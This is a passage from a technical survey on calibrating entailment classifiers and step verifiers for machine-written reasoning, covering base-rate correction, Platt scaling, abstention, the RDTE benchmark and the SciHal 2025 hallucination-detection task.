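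Label smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, which helps only where a model is too confident. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1 but raised it on SNLI and slightly on MultiNLI. According to Park and Caragea, it also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.5 points on SNLI and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

Park and Caragea proposed training on blends of easy and difficult examples instead. This lowered BERT's ECE to 2.7 on MultiNLI and 5.5 on HellaSWAG without labels from the new domains and with almost no change in accuracy. The result depends heavily on how the examples are blended, since the standard method of blending random pairs raised the ECE on MultiNLI to 19.5.

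### When the base rate changes

A classifier's scores also depend on how common each label was in its training data. For example, a third of the pairs in SNLI are labelled entailment, and the scores of a classifier trained on it reflect that rate. In a hypothetical case, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on such data gives a step an entailment score of 0.80, but the developer is using it on material where only one step in ten is valid.

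The correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. If $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the base rate in training and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the one in the new material, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4. The odds of entailment are 1/2 in the training data and 1/9 in the new material, so the corrected odds are $4 \times \frac{1/9}{1/2} \approx 0.89$. This is a probability of about 0.47, so a step that scored 0.80 is slightly more likely to be invalid than valid.

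A step would need an original score of about 0.95 to have an actual 80% chance of being valid. The correction can also raise scores. If 85% of steps are valid, as among the logical steps that Jacovi and colleagues collected, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.98, and an original score of 0.26 is enough for an 80% chance.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the base-rate odds by the strength of the evidence to get the odds that a step is valid. In the example, valid steps receive a score of 0.80 eight times as often as invalid ones, so the strength of the evidence is 8. The formula keeps this 8 and replaces the base rate.

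The formula fails when the text has changed as well, because the same score may then be stronger or weaker evidence that a step is valid. Suppose the new steps are fluent scientific prose that repeats many words from the premise, and valid steps receive a score of 0.80 only twice as often as invalid ones. The odds that a step with this score is valid are then $2 \times 1/9$, which is an 18% chance rather than the 47% the formula gives. The formula can also fail if contradictions become rarer or more common among the invalid steps, since a classifier may recognise contradictions more easily than neutral steps.

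A developer also needs to know the new base rate. One older statistical method estimates it without labels by correcting the scores, averaging them to get a new estimate, and repeating the process. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried this method on Jev, a commercial, general-purpose decision model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. Jev is not an entailment classifier, and its task in the study was to detect problems such as deception and unsupported claims in language models' output.

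Jev ranked cases well, but in a typical test set its average probability differed from the true share of problems by 12.5 points. The label-free correction lowered the median F1 of its decisions from 0.71 to between 0.57 and 0.69. The errors evidently did not come from a change in base rate detectable from the scores alone.

### Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled steps

With labelled steps from the new domain, a developer can correct the scores without knowing why they are wrong. A reasonable procedure is:

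1. Draw whole chains of reasoning at random from the material the verifier will check, and ask specialists to label every step. The sample should keep the natural mix of valid and invalid steps, because balancing it would hide the base rate.
2. Split the chains into two halves. Use the first half to fit the correction and choose a threshold.
3. Measure precision, recall and ECE on the second half, without further adjustments.

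A common correction is Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first number, $a$, makes the scores more or less extreme, and $b$ moves them all up or down. The base-rate formula is the case where $a = 1$ and $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old, about −1.5 in the example above. For a model with two labels, temperature scaling is the case where $b = 0$, so it can't make the shift that a new base rate requires.

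Even a few hundred labels leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose the second half contains 300 steps and the verifier accepts 100 of them, 90 correctly. The standard error of its 90% precision is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If only one step in ten is valid, the 300 steps will include about 30 valid ones, and a recall of 80% has a standard error of 7 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because steps from the same chain often share an error.

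ECE is also noisy on small test sets, and those used by Guo and colleagues averaged about 160 cases. Jev's median ECE was 16.8 points, but a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 7.4, because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy in small bins.

When accepting a bad step would have serious consequences, a developer can choose the threshold by the worst error rate that remains plausible. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) describes such a procedure. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted claims and the errors among them, then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate. It picks the threshold that accepts the most claims while keeping this bound below a target, and accepts no claims if no threshold qualifies.

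To be 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted steps are bad, a developer needs at least 59 accepted steps with no errors, or 93 with one error. These numbers apply to a single confidence threshold chosen in advance. If the developer tries many thresholds, at least one is more likely to pass by chance, so the formal guarantee no longer holds and the chosen threshold needs to be checked on fresh data.

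*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses a detector that includes BART trained on MultiNLI. It sets the detector's threshold using only labelled hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model), about 600 per dataset. To catch at least 95% of hallucinations, it sets the threshold just low enough to flag about 95% of the labelled ones. Because the calculation leaves out correct answers, a change in base rate alone does not affect this guarantee, but there is also no limit on how many correct answers the detector will flag. The guarantee holds only if new hallucinations resemble the labelled ones, so it does not apply to a new domain.

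Much smaller samples can help, but not reliably. Choosing thresholds from ten labelled cases raised Jev's median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79. On the test sets with the most carefully checked labels, however, the default threshold of 0.5 was already adequate, and choosing a new one from ten cases lowered F1 by about 0.025.

### Calibration of recent verifiers

There is little direct evidence on ordinary entailment classifiers applied to machine-written text, and it is weak. Cherif (2026, *HalluScan*) used DeBERTa trained on MultiNLI to look for hallucinations in 600 answers by four small language models, and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 36.8 points. The answers covered science and common misconceptions, general knowledge, and school science.

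The base rates alone would make good calibration difficult, since about 93% of the answers in the first group contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% in the last. DeBERTa's ranking was also unreliable. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct answer, ranged from 0.33 to 0.77 in the first group, depending on which model had written the answers. Guessing would give 0.5. Platt scaling can't fix the ranking because it normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged. These figures are imprecise, though, because each group had only 50 answers per model.

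Process reward models are better studied, mostly in mathematics. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested one with 7 billion parameters on partial solutions by six language models, and interpreted its score as the chance that the language model would go on to reach the right answer. This chance differs from the validity of a step, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after valid steps.

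The reward model's expected calibration error ranged from 10 to 28 points on MATH500, whose problems resemble its training material, and from 24 to 51 on the harder AIME competition problems. Most of the errors were overestimates. Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections usually failed on AIME because they adjust similar scores in the same way, while the size of the error varied from problem to problem.

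Park and colleagues retrained the model's last layer on solutions to 500 other problems, which brought its expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME below 10 points for every language model. The lowest ECE, 0.4 points, was easy to achieve because that language model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, got good results with Platt scaling on less severe shifts. They tested their company's decision model, which has about 26 billion parameters and assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers. On 16,548 steps from mathematical solutions, the model's expected calibration error fell from 7.3 to 1.1 points after they fitted the scaling on 100 labelled solutions, or roughly 500 steps. A process reward model reached 1.2 with the same labels, so the benefit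 was not specific to the company's design.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also fitted the correction on mathematical answers and applied it to other subjects, testing whole answers rather than individual steps. The table gives the decision model's ECE on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks.

| Correction | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| Fitted on mathematics | 8.8 | 14.2 |
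| Fitted on 100 answers from the same subject | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The correction fitted on mathematics helped the first judge a little, but labels from the subject being tested helped more. The second judge used the same language model's ordinary word probabilities, and the mathematics correction made its calibration worse than no correction in all four other subjects tested. The largest increase in ECE was on an instruction-following test, from 19.9 to 30.0 points.

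The corrected decision model's confidence scores were also too high on harder mathematics problems. On one set of hard problems, it gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones 89% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

### Abstaining from a verdict

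A verifier can also withhold a verdict when its confidence is low and pass the step to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict, and its risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If the confidence scores are informative, risk should fall as coverage falls.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses an entailment classifier's confidence scores on scientific text. A language model splits a scientific claim or question into simpler conditions, and DeBERTa compares each condition with sentences from research abstracts. The claims and abstracts are human-written, but the conditions are machine-written. DeBERTa was trained on general collections including SNLI and MultiNLI, and the researchers did not recalibrate it or train it on scientific text. For each condition, the system subtracts the highest contradiction score from the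 highest entailment score, and a large difference in either direction counts as high confidence.

They report that abstaining often halved the risk, but abstaining on only a few cases increased it on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. For all six language models tested, risk was higher at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5% to 54.2% and then 56.0%. The first cases the system set aside were thus right more often than the ones it kept. One weakness of the confidence score is that a small difference can mean either that the abstract is irrelevant or that its sentences conflict.

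On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, risk fell from about 60% at full coverage to about 51% at 80% coverage. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off DeBERTa, the system answered "not enough information" by default and was 100% accurate, so that seems to have been the correct label for every claim in the test. The experiment therefore measured only how often the full system wrongly found support or contradiction, which is weak evidence of how well it checks claims.

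Abstention has worked better in some tests of generative models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that checked its own answers had a risk of 27.1% at 80% coverage on school science questions, compared with 36.9% when average word probability was the confidence score. Self-checking helped less on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It reduced risk from 44.4% to 39.5%, while using the total probability of the answer's words gave a risk of 37.5%. For Jev, keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised median accuracy from 79% to 93%.

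Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested abstention on individual steps. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 1,152 steps from machine-written mathematical solutions. Errors appeared in 11.2% of the steps, and accepting every step would have been 88.9% accurate. The model was only 77.4% accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but it found some of the errors, with an F1 of 0.40.

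Ye and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by having it judge each step ten more times and calculating how much the verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, disagreed. Setting aside the least certain steps gave an average F1 of about 0.50 over coverage levels from 30% to 100%, while setting aside steps at random gave 0.40. Disagreement between repeated verdicts helped identify some of the model's mistakes, but the remaining verdicts were still far from reliable.

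## Generated science reasoning: the RDTE test of entailment classifiers

RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment) tests entailment classifiers directly on generated reasoning. It contains about 1,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote about school science and Wikipedia topics, each with a human label. An off-the-shelf entailment classifier did poorly on these steps, while a small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels did much better. Most of the evidence suggests that the improvement came from learning the strict standard behind RDTE's labels, rather than the subject or the way language models write.

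### Human-written science steps and their verifiers

RDTE grew out of research on entailment trees, which show how an answer follows from known facts through a series of small steps. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 such trees. Three trained students wrote the trees for questions from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice school science questions, and the work took about 600 hours.

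The trees contain 5,881 steps, most of which combine two facts into a conclusion. One step starts from the facts that reflective objects reflect light and that a mirror is a reflective object, and concludes that a mirror reflects light. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a more specific rule, for example that species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. The instructions given to the writers defined entailment as what a person would typically infer, which is close to SNLI's everyday standard.

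EntailmentBank contains only valid steps, so training a verifier on it requires invalid steps from another source. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used an early version of their system to generate proofs of wrong answers to the same questions. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers judged separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed, which produced 3,391 labelled steps. The rabbit step counts as valid under this scheme, even though the premise that animals have six legs is false.

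The Entailer model has 11 billion parameters. It generates proofs, scores each premise for truth and each step for validity, and keeps the proofs with the highest scores. Users judged that more than 70% of these proofs clearly showed how the answer followed, so a sizeable minority passed the model's own checks but did not convince a reader.

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) trained RoBERTa to distinguish valid steps from EntailmentBank from automatically created invalid ones. Its system, NLProofS, uses this verifier to guide its proof search. When the available facts included irrelevant ones, 33.3% of NLProofS's proofs were fully correct, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier method. A proof counted as correct if it matched the human-written tree, so these figures do not measure how often the verifier judged a generated step correctly.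 NLProofS also builds proofs differently from the earlier method, so the verifier may account for only part of the gain.

Entailer multiplies the scores in a chain of reasoning, while NLProofS takes the lowest. If a chain has certain premises and five steps that each score 0.9, Entailer's method gives 0.59 and NLProofS's gives 0.9. A threshold that suits one system would therefore be wrong for the other, even if both gave every step the same score.

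### How RDTE grades a step

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Nathaniel Weir and colleagues tested verifiers directly on generated steps. Each item in RDTE is a decomposition, a set of two or three premises that a language model proposed as a proof of a hypothesis. RDTE has 267 decompositions for ARC science questions and 775 for HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The hypotheses are correct answers, tempting wrong answers or intermediate statements from longer proofs.

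A decomposition works backwards from the hypothesis, whereas a chain of reasoning usually works forwards to a conclusion. The verifier has a similar task in both cases, which is to decide whether the premises support the hypothesis.

The grading scheme comes from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Annotators scored each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and for whether it added anything to the other premises. For science questions, they also scored its truth. They then gave the whole decomposition a sufficiency score from 1 to 5, following a list of more than 30 conditions. A decomposition that scores 4 or 5 counts as valid, and it can get a 4 if it leaves out a minor fact that a 10-year-old would supply.

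The table paraphrases three science decompositions from Weir and colleagues.

| Hypothesis | Proposed premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity keeps the Moon's orbit from changing. | Gravity stops orbiting objects from changing their orbit. The Moon orbits the Earth. | Acceptable |
| Gravity keeps the Moon's orbit from changing. | Gravity makes objects orbit. People weigh less on the Moon. Orbiting objects never change their orbit. | Invalid: one premise is irrelevant and another is not always true |
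| Erosion best explains the Grand Canyon's width. | The canyon's landscape has become wider. Erosion can change a landscape. The canyon is a landscape. | 2 out of 5: nothing links erosion to the widening |

The third example would be difficult for a classifier that relies on shared words, because the premises mention the canyon, its width and erosion.

In RDTE, 27% of the decompositions passed. Annotators found an irrelevant premise in 49% of all decompositions and a redundant one in 36%. A false premise appeared in 28% of the science decompositions. The prompts asked for many alternative proofs, and some of the hypotheses were wrong answers that have no sound proof, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-4 and ChatGPT reason badly when they answer questions.

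RDTE's annotators agreed on 79% of the labels before resolving their differences, compared with 70% for the crowdworkers who labelled Entailer's steps. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53 for RDTE and 0.34 for Entailer. However, all four RDTE annotators were among the paper's authors and had developed the conditions together, so people who learned the scheme from written instructions might agree less often.

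RDTE's rules also differ from ordinary entailment in ways that make the labels harder to interpret:

- **False premises.** A science decomposition with a clearly false premise can score at most 3, so the proof about the six-legged rabbit would fail. NLI classifiers learn to assume that the premise is true.
- **Irrelevant premises.** A clearly irrelevant premise also limits the score to 3, even if the other premises prove the hypothesis.
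- **Restatements.** A premise that merely repeats the hypothesis usually limits the score to 2, although every statement entails itself.

An entailment classifier that performed its original task perfectly would accept all three kinds of decomposition, but RDTE would count each acceptance as an error. Some of the classifiers' apparent failures may therefore be correct by the standards of that original task.

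Another RDTE rule gives a score of 1 to any decomposition whose premises contain words such as "therefore" or "thus". That makes sense for a list of separate facts, but generated chains of reasoning often contain them. A verifier trained on RDTE's standard might reject sound steps in ordinary chains because of their wording.

### F0.5 and the score for accepting everything

Weir and colleagues measured performance with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. They chose it because a bad step that passes the verifier can send a search for a proof down a useless path, while a rejected good step may have alternatives. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ for valid steps, the general formula is

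$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels had a precision of 68% and a recall of 57% on science. GPT-4 itself, with the grading rules and worked examples in its prompt, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 90%. Their scores are

$$\frac{1.25 \times 0.68 \times 0.57}{0.25 \times 0.68 + 0.57} \approx 0.655 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.25 \times 0.55 \times 0.90}{0.25 \times 0.55 + 0.90} \approx 0.596$$

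The published scores are 66 and 59, with the small differences due to rounding. The order reverses under F1, where the small classifier scores 62 and GPT-4 scores 68. Which one is better depends on the use. A proof search can tolerate the small classifier discarding 43% of the valid steps, but a reviewer who has to investigate every rejected step may prefer GPT-4.

A verifier that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $\pi$, so its score is $1.25\pi/(1+0.25\pi)$. At RDTE's overall base rate of 27%, this score is 32 on the 100-point scale. The science and Wikipedia sets may have different base rates, but the published results limit how high or low each rate could be.

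ChatGPT, for example, accepted 97% of the valid science decompositions with a precision of 31%. It therefore accepted a share $0.97\pi/0.31$ of all science decompositions, where $\pi$ is the base rate for science. This share cannot exceed 1, so the base rate is at most 32%. ChatGPT's Wikipedia results give the same limit, so accepting everything would score at most 37 on either set. Since Wikipedia questions supply about three quarters of the data, their base rate must also be at least 25%, and accepting everything on that set would score between 29 and 37.

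### Scores on generated steps

The table gives precision and recall as percentages, with F0.5 on the same scale. NELLIE is an earlier system for building entailment trees.

| Verifier | Science: precision / recall | Science: F0.5 | Wikipedia: precision / recall | Wikipedia: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | up to 32 / 100 | up to 37 | 25–32 / 100 | 29–37 |
| NELLIE's RoBERTa classifier | 33 / 76 | 37 | 32 / 95 | 36 |
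| Off-the-shelf NLI classifier | 42 / 68 | 45 | 39 / 85 | 44 |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 45 / 68 | 48 | 33 / 90 | 38 |
| ChatGPT, rules and examples | 31 / 97 | 36 | 30 / 95 | 35 |
| GPT-4, rules only | 59 / 57 | 58 | 47 / 60 | 49 |
| GPT-4, rules and examples | 55 / 90 | 59 | 49 / 74 | 53 |
| ChatGPT trained on GPT-4's labels | 46 / 58 | 48 | 52 / 49 | 51 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 / 57 | 66 | 56 / 56 | 56 |

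On both sets, the off-the-shelf classifier scored at least seven points higher than accepting every inference would, so it could partly tell valid inferences from invalid ones. NELLIE's classifier and the prompted ChatGPT may have had almost no ability to do this. Entailer did fairly well on science, the subject it was trained on, but on Wikipedia questions it barely beat the highest score that accepting everything could get.

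Precision is low partly because few of the decompositions are valid. If 27% of the science set is valid, the off-the-shelf classifier accepted 68% of the valid decompositions and about 35% of the invalid ones. If 85% of steps were valid, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of 92%, which could hide how many invalid steps the classifier accepts.

The off-the-shelf classifier was also trained on science questions, so it is not a clean test of direct transfer from general text. Weir and colleagues call it RoBERTa, but their link leads to a version of DeBERTa trained on about 600 datasets, including the science question sets ARC and QASC. RDTE's decompositions came from training questions, so the classifier may already have seen some of the science questions with their correct answers. Having seen the answers would help, because no decomposition of a wrong science answer passed the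 annotators' rules. A classifier trained only on SNLI or MultiNLI might well score below 45, but the study did not include one.

GPT-4's results depended heavily on the threshold. It scored more generously than the annotators on the five-point scale, often giving a 4 to decompositions they had judged invalid. With the rules alone and a threshold of 4, GPT-4 accepted every valid science decomposition, but only 39% of those it accepted were valid. Raising the threshold to 5 increased precision to 59% and cut recall to 57%. The table uses the stricter threshold, which Weir and colleagues chose because it scored better on RDTE itself, so GPT-4's figures are somewhat inflated.

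Both prompted models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current language models would check the same steps. The comparison between small classifiers remains more relevant because developers still use models of this type and size.

### Why the distilled classifier did better

A proof search calls its entailment classifier hundreds of times per question, and GPT-4 was too slow and expensive for that. Weir and colleagues therefore distilled GPT-4's judgments into NELLIE's RoBERTa classifier. GPT-4 first labeled about 24,000 decompositions for each subject, applying the grading rules without worked examples. The researchers then trained a science version of the classifier on 18,300 of the labeled decompositions and a Wikipedia version on 20,400.

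The science version of the student scored 66, compared with 58 for GPT-4 with the same rules and no examples. The two had the same recall, so the student did not trade recall for precision. It may have outscored GPT-4 because some of GPT-4's errors were random and partly cancelled out over thousands of examples. GPT-4's labels were imperfect, as the rank correlation between its scores and the annotators' was 0.61 for science and 0.44 for Wikipedia questions.

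Training on these labels may have changed the subject, the source of the text and the standard for a valid step all at once. The change of subject is the least likely explanation for the science result. NELLIE's classifier had already trained on EntailmentBank, Entailer's steps and QASC, which all cover school science, and it still scored only 37 before distillation. Distillation raised its score by 29 points on science and 20 on the less familiar Wikipedia questions. If the main benefit had been learning a new subject, the gain should have been larger on Wikipedia, although GPT-4's less accurate labels there may have limited it.

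Training on machine-written text does not by itself explain the gain either. Entailer was trained on thousands of generated school-science steps with human labels, yet it scored 48 on science, 18 points below the much smaller distilled classifier. But an older language model wrote those steps, and the new training set has far more of them. Some of the gain may come from learning the particular errors that GPT-4 and ChatGPT make.

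The evidence for the labelling standard is stronger because it includes a second test set, BaRDa, an older collection of generated decompositions. BaRDa's annotators had only general instructions to decide whether the reasoning went wrong, and they accepted most of what they saw. Weir and colleagues tested the small classifiers on both datasets, and GPT-4 on both with each set of instructions. The table shows the F0.5 scores.

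| Verifier | RDTE, science | RDTE, Wikipedia | BaRDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BaRDa's instructions | 44 | 48 | 83 |
| GPT-4, RDTE's rules and examples | 59 | 53 | 76 |
| Off-the-shelf NLI classifier | 45 | 44 | 79 |
| RoBERTa before distillation | 37 | 36 | 72 |
| RoBERTa after distillation | 66 | 56 | 72 |

Both rows use the same GPT-4 weights, so the model's knowledge of science and exposure to generated text did not change. Changing only the prompt raised its science score on RDTE by 15 points and lowered its BaRDa score by 7. On each dataset, the prompt that matched the dataset's standard scored higher. The threshold of 5 explains only part of this pattern, since the RDTE prompt still scored 55 on science and 81 on BaRDa with a threshold of 4.

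Distillation left RoBERTa's F0.5 on BaRDa unchanged, because precision rose from 68% to 83% while recall fell from 95% to 47%. The classifier had become much stricter, which helped on RDTE but brought no net benefit under BaRDa's looser standard. The off-the-shelf classifier scored 21 points lower than the distilled RoBERTa on RDTE's science questions but 7 points higher on BaRDa.

Greater strictness may not explain the whole gain on RDTE, since a good classifier also has to choose which steps to reject. Testing the original RoBERTa with a higher threshold would show how much of the gain is possible without further training. Researchers could also relabel older science steps under RDTE's rules and train a second classifier on them. If it matched the distilled classifier, most of the gain would come from the new labeling standard. If it didn't, some of the gain would come from the newly generated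 text.

The results imply that the choice of labelling rules matters as much as the choice of text when building a step verifier. A developer could collect thousands of generated steps from the right subject and still get a poor verifier if the labels reflected a different standard for sufficient support. Weir and colleagues expect the rules to need rethinking for each new subject. They trained a separate distilled classifier for each subject, so their experiment doesn't show how well one works outside its own.

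### Effects on a search for proofs

Weir and colleagues also built the distilled models into TREEWISE, a system that answers a question by searching for an entailment tree. For each possible answer, it does the following:

1. It retrieves relevant text and checks whether any passage already proves the answer.
2. If none does, a language model proposes about 40 decompositions, or about 80 for the answer itself.
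3. Entailment classifiers discard the decompositions that they judge invalid.
4. The system repeats the process on the remaining premises until it finds a complete tree or has expanded 80 statements.

The researchers compared a version that used the distilled ChatGPT and RoBERTa models as filters with one that used a prompted ChatGPT and NELLIE's original classifier. GPT-4 scored every step of each tree under RDTE's rules, and the lowest score became the tree's quality grade.

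| Questions and source of facts | Answer accuracy | Tree quality |
|---|---|---|
| Science, curated science facts | 72.8% → 79.2% | 71.6 → 75.2 |
| Science, Wikipedia | 69.0% → 73.2% | 71.9 → 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% → 51.3% | 62.9 → 66.6 |

The distilled filters probably helped. Accuracy rose in all three tests, and the gain of 6.4 points on the 340-question science test is about 22 more correct answers. The standard error of that difference would be about 3.3 points if the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, but it is probably smaller because they answered the same ones.

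The contribution of the small classifier, RoBERTa, is less clear because both filters were replaced together. Weir and colleagues also tested two simpler systems that generate several candidate trees and use ChatGPT to pick the best. Replacing the ordinary ChatGPT with the distilled one changed the systems' accuracy by between −1.9 and +5.5 points, with an average gain of about 2. The larger gains in TREEWISE may come partly from RoBERTa, but TREEWISE also uses its filters far more often. Testing TREEWISE with only that filter replaced would measure RoBERTa's contribution directly.

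The improvement in tree quality is weaker evidence because GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the grades. Filters trained to imitate GPT-4 will tend to keep steps that GPT-4 rates highly, including any that it overrates. A gain of three or four points could reflect better reasoning, closer agreement with GPT-4's mistakes, or both. Human grades for a sample of trees would separate these possibilities.

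Answer accuracy does not have this problem, since the correct answers came from the original question sets, but it has a different limitation. RDTE's science rules penalise false premises, so GPT-4's labels also contain information about which science statements are true. A filter that learned some of those facts could reject bad proofs and raise accuracy without getting better at judging whether a conclusion follows. This hardly matters for a question-answering system, but a developer who wants to check a step's logic separately from its facts would need a score for each, as in Entailer.

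### Better results under a looser standard

Ordinary NLI classifiers can score much higher on science explanations when the labels are less strict. *Minds versus Machines* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares several models with crowdworkers on ten datasets. The models and crowdworkers judged only whether a premise supported a hypothesis, so neutral and contradiction became a single label. Two of the datasets use explanations as premises: Entailer's science steps, and ECQA, whose explanations concern everyday common sense. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, on 100 examples from each.

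| Judge | Entailer's science steps | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on NLI data | 87 | 37 |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 90 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 48 |
| Crowdworkers | 91 | 48 |

RoBERTa came within four points of the crowdworkers on Entailer's steps and scored higher than GPT-4. Samples of 100 are too small to rank the judges reliably, and GPT-4 scored 86 on the full dataset. Even so, RoBERTa scored far higher on Entailer's steps than similar classifiers did on RDTE.

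The difference in standards probably explains much of this. Entailer's crowdworkers labelled whether a conclusion followed, and that label did not penalise false or irrelevant premises. Many of the dataset's bad steps also came from attempts to prove wrong answers, and such steps may be easier to recognise than a plausible proof with one missing link. Entailer's own score of 90 is unsurprising because it had trained on data of this kind.

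The ECQA scores are hard to interpret because even people scored only 48. A judge who gave every example the same label would also score 48 if about 92% of the examples had that label. The sample may have been too one-sided to show whether anyone could recognise a bad explanation.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested a verifier on explanations that language models had written. They started with Flan-T5-xxl, a Google language model, and trained it on general inference, reading comprehension and common-sense explanations, all written by people. Instead of learning a fixed label for each pair, the model learned to give a better-supported hypothesis $h$ a higher score than a worse-supported one $h'$ for the same premise $p$. A loss function with this purpose is

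$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - s(p,h) + s(p,h')\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the support score and $m$ is the margin by which the better hypothesis should win. (The formula in the paper has the signs of the two scores reversed, which would reward the wrong order.) Ranking avoids the need to decide exactly where sufficient support begins, the point on which RDTE and BaRDa differ. On the seven datasets outside the training data, the ranking version averaged 82, compared with 79 for a version trained on fixed labels. On Entailer's steps the two were almost equal, at 86 and 85.

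The researchers then had four language models generate several chains of reasoning for each multiple-choice question. The verifier scored how well each chain supported its answer, and a vote among the ten highest-scoring chains decided the final answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 6% over three question sets, compared with a vote among all the chains. For ChatGPT, the gain was only about 1.5%.

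These gains show that a verifier trained on human-written text can be useful on generated reasoning without labelled examples of it, but not that the verifier identifies bad steps. It treated each chain as a single premise and checked only whether the answer followed from it, so a consistent chain built on a false statement could still get a high score.

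## Answers from an AI research assistant: the SciHal 2025 task

For SciHal 2025, a competition in detecting false or unsupported claims, the scientific publisher Elsevier took claims from answers that its research assistant, Scopus AI, had written to users' research questions. Scopus AI is a working product, whereas the generated steps in RDTE were proofs that researchers had asked language models to write. Competitors had to decide whether the abstracts each answer drew on supported the claim. Fine-tuned entailment classifiers did about as well as the best prompted language model, but neither did well, partly because experts often disagreed about the claims in the test.

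### Where the claims and labels came from

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Elsevier built the dataset. From more than 50,000 user questions, Elsevier kept 488 in engineering, environmental science, medicine, computer science, and the agricultural and biological sciences. Scopus AI answered each question using up to 20 abstracts. The organisers extracted 4,592 claims from the answers, along with the abstracts cited for them.

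| Label | Share of claims | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 39% | At least one passage supports the claim and none contradicts it |
| Unverifiable | 24% | The abstracts do not cover the claim, or do not cover part of it |
| Contradiction | 37% | The claim has a wrong name or number, reverses a statement, omits a critical condition or misinterprets the abstracts |

"Contradiction" is broader in SciHal than in SNLI. In one example from the guidelines, an abstract says that regular exercise, combined with a balanced diet, can reduce heart disease and improve mental health. The claim that exercise mainly improves mental well-being counts as a contradiction because it leaves out the condition about diet. Under SNLI's instructions, it would probably be neutral. Omissions and misinterpretations make up 35% of SciHal's contradictions, so a classifier trained on general NLI data has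 to learn a broader definition of contradiction as well as adapt to a new kind of text.

Most of the errors are also artificial. To balance the labels, the organisers had a language model rewrite a random 65% of the claims to make them false (several competitors give the figure as 75%). Some of these rewrites evidently failed, since 39% of the claims were labelled as entailments although only 35% were left unaltered. Planted errors may be easier to detect than the assistant's own, but Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for the unaltered claims.

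A specialist in the field labelled each claim and wrote a short justification, which took about seven minutes per claim. Elsevier compared this label with the one from its own language-model detector. If the two matched, the claim went into an easier training batch of 2,092. If they differed, a second specialist labelled the claim independently, and a third chose the final label after reading both justifications. These disputed claims made up a second training batch of 1,500 and the test set of 1,000.

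The first two specialists agreed on only 55% of the disputed claims, with a kappa of 0.30. The competition's measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels in proportion to how common each label is:

$$\text{weighted } F_1 = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, F_1^{(k)}$$

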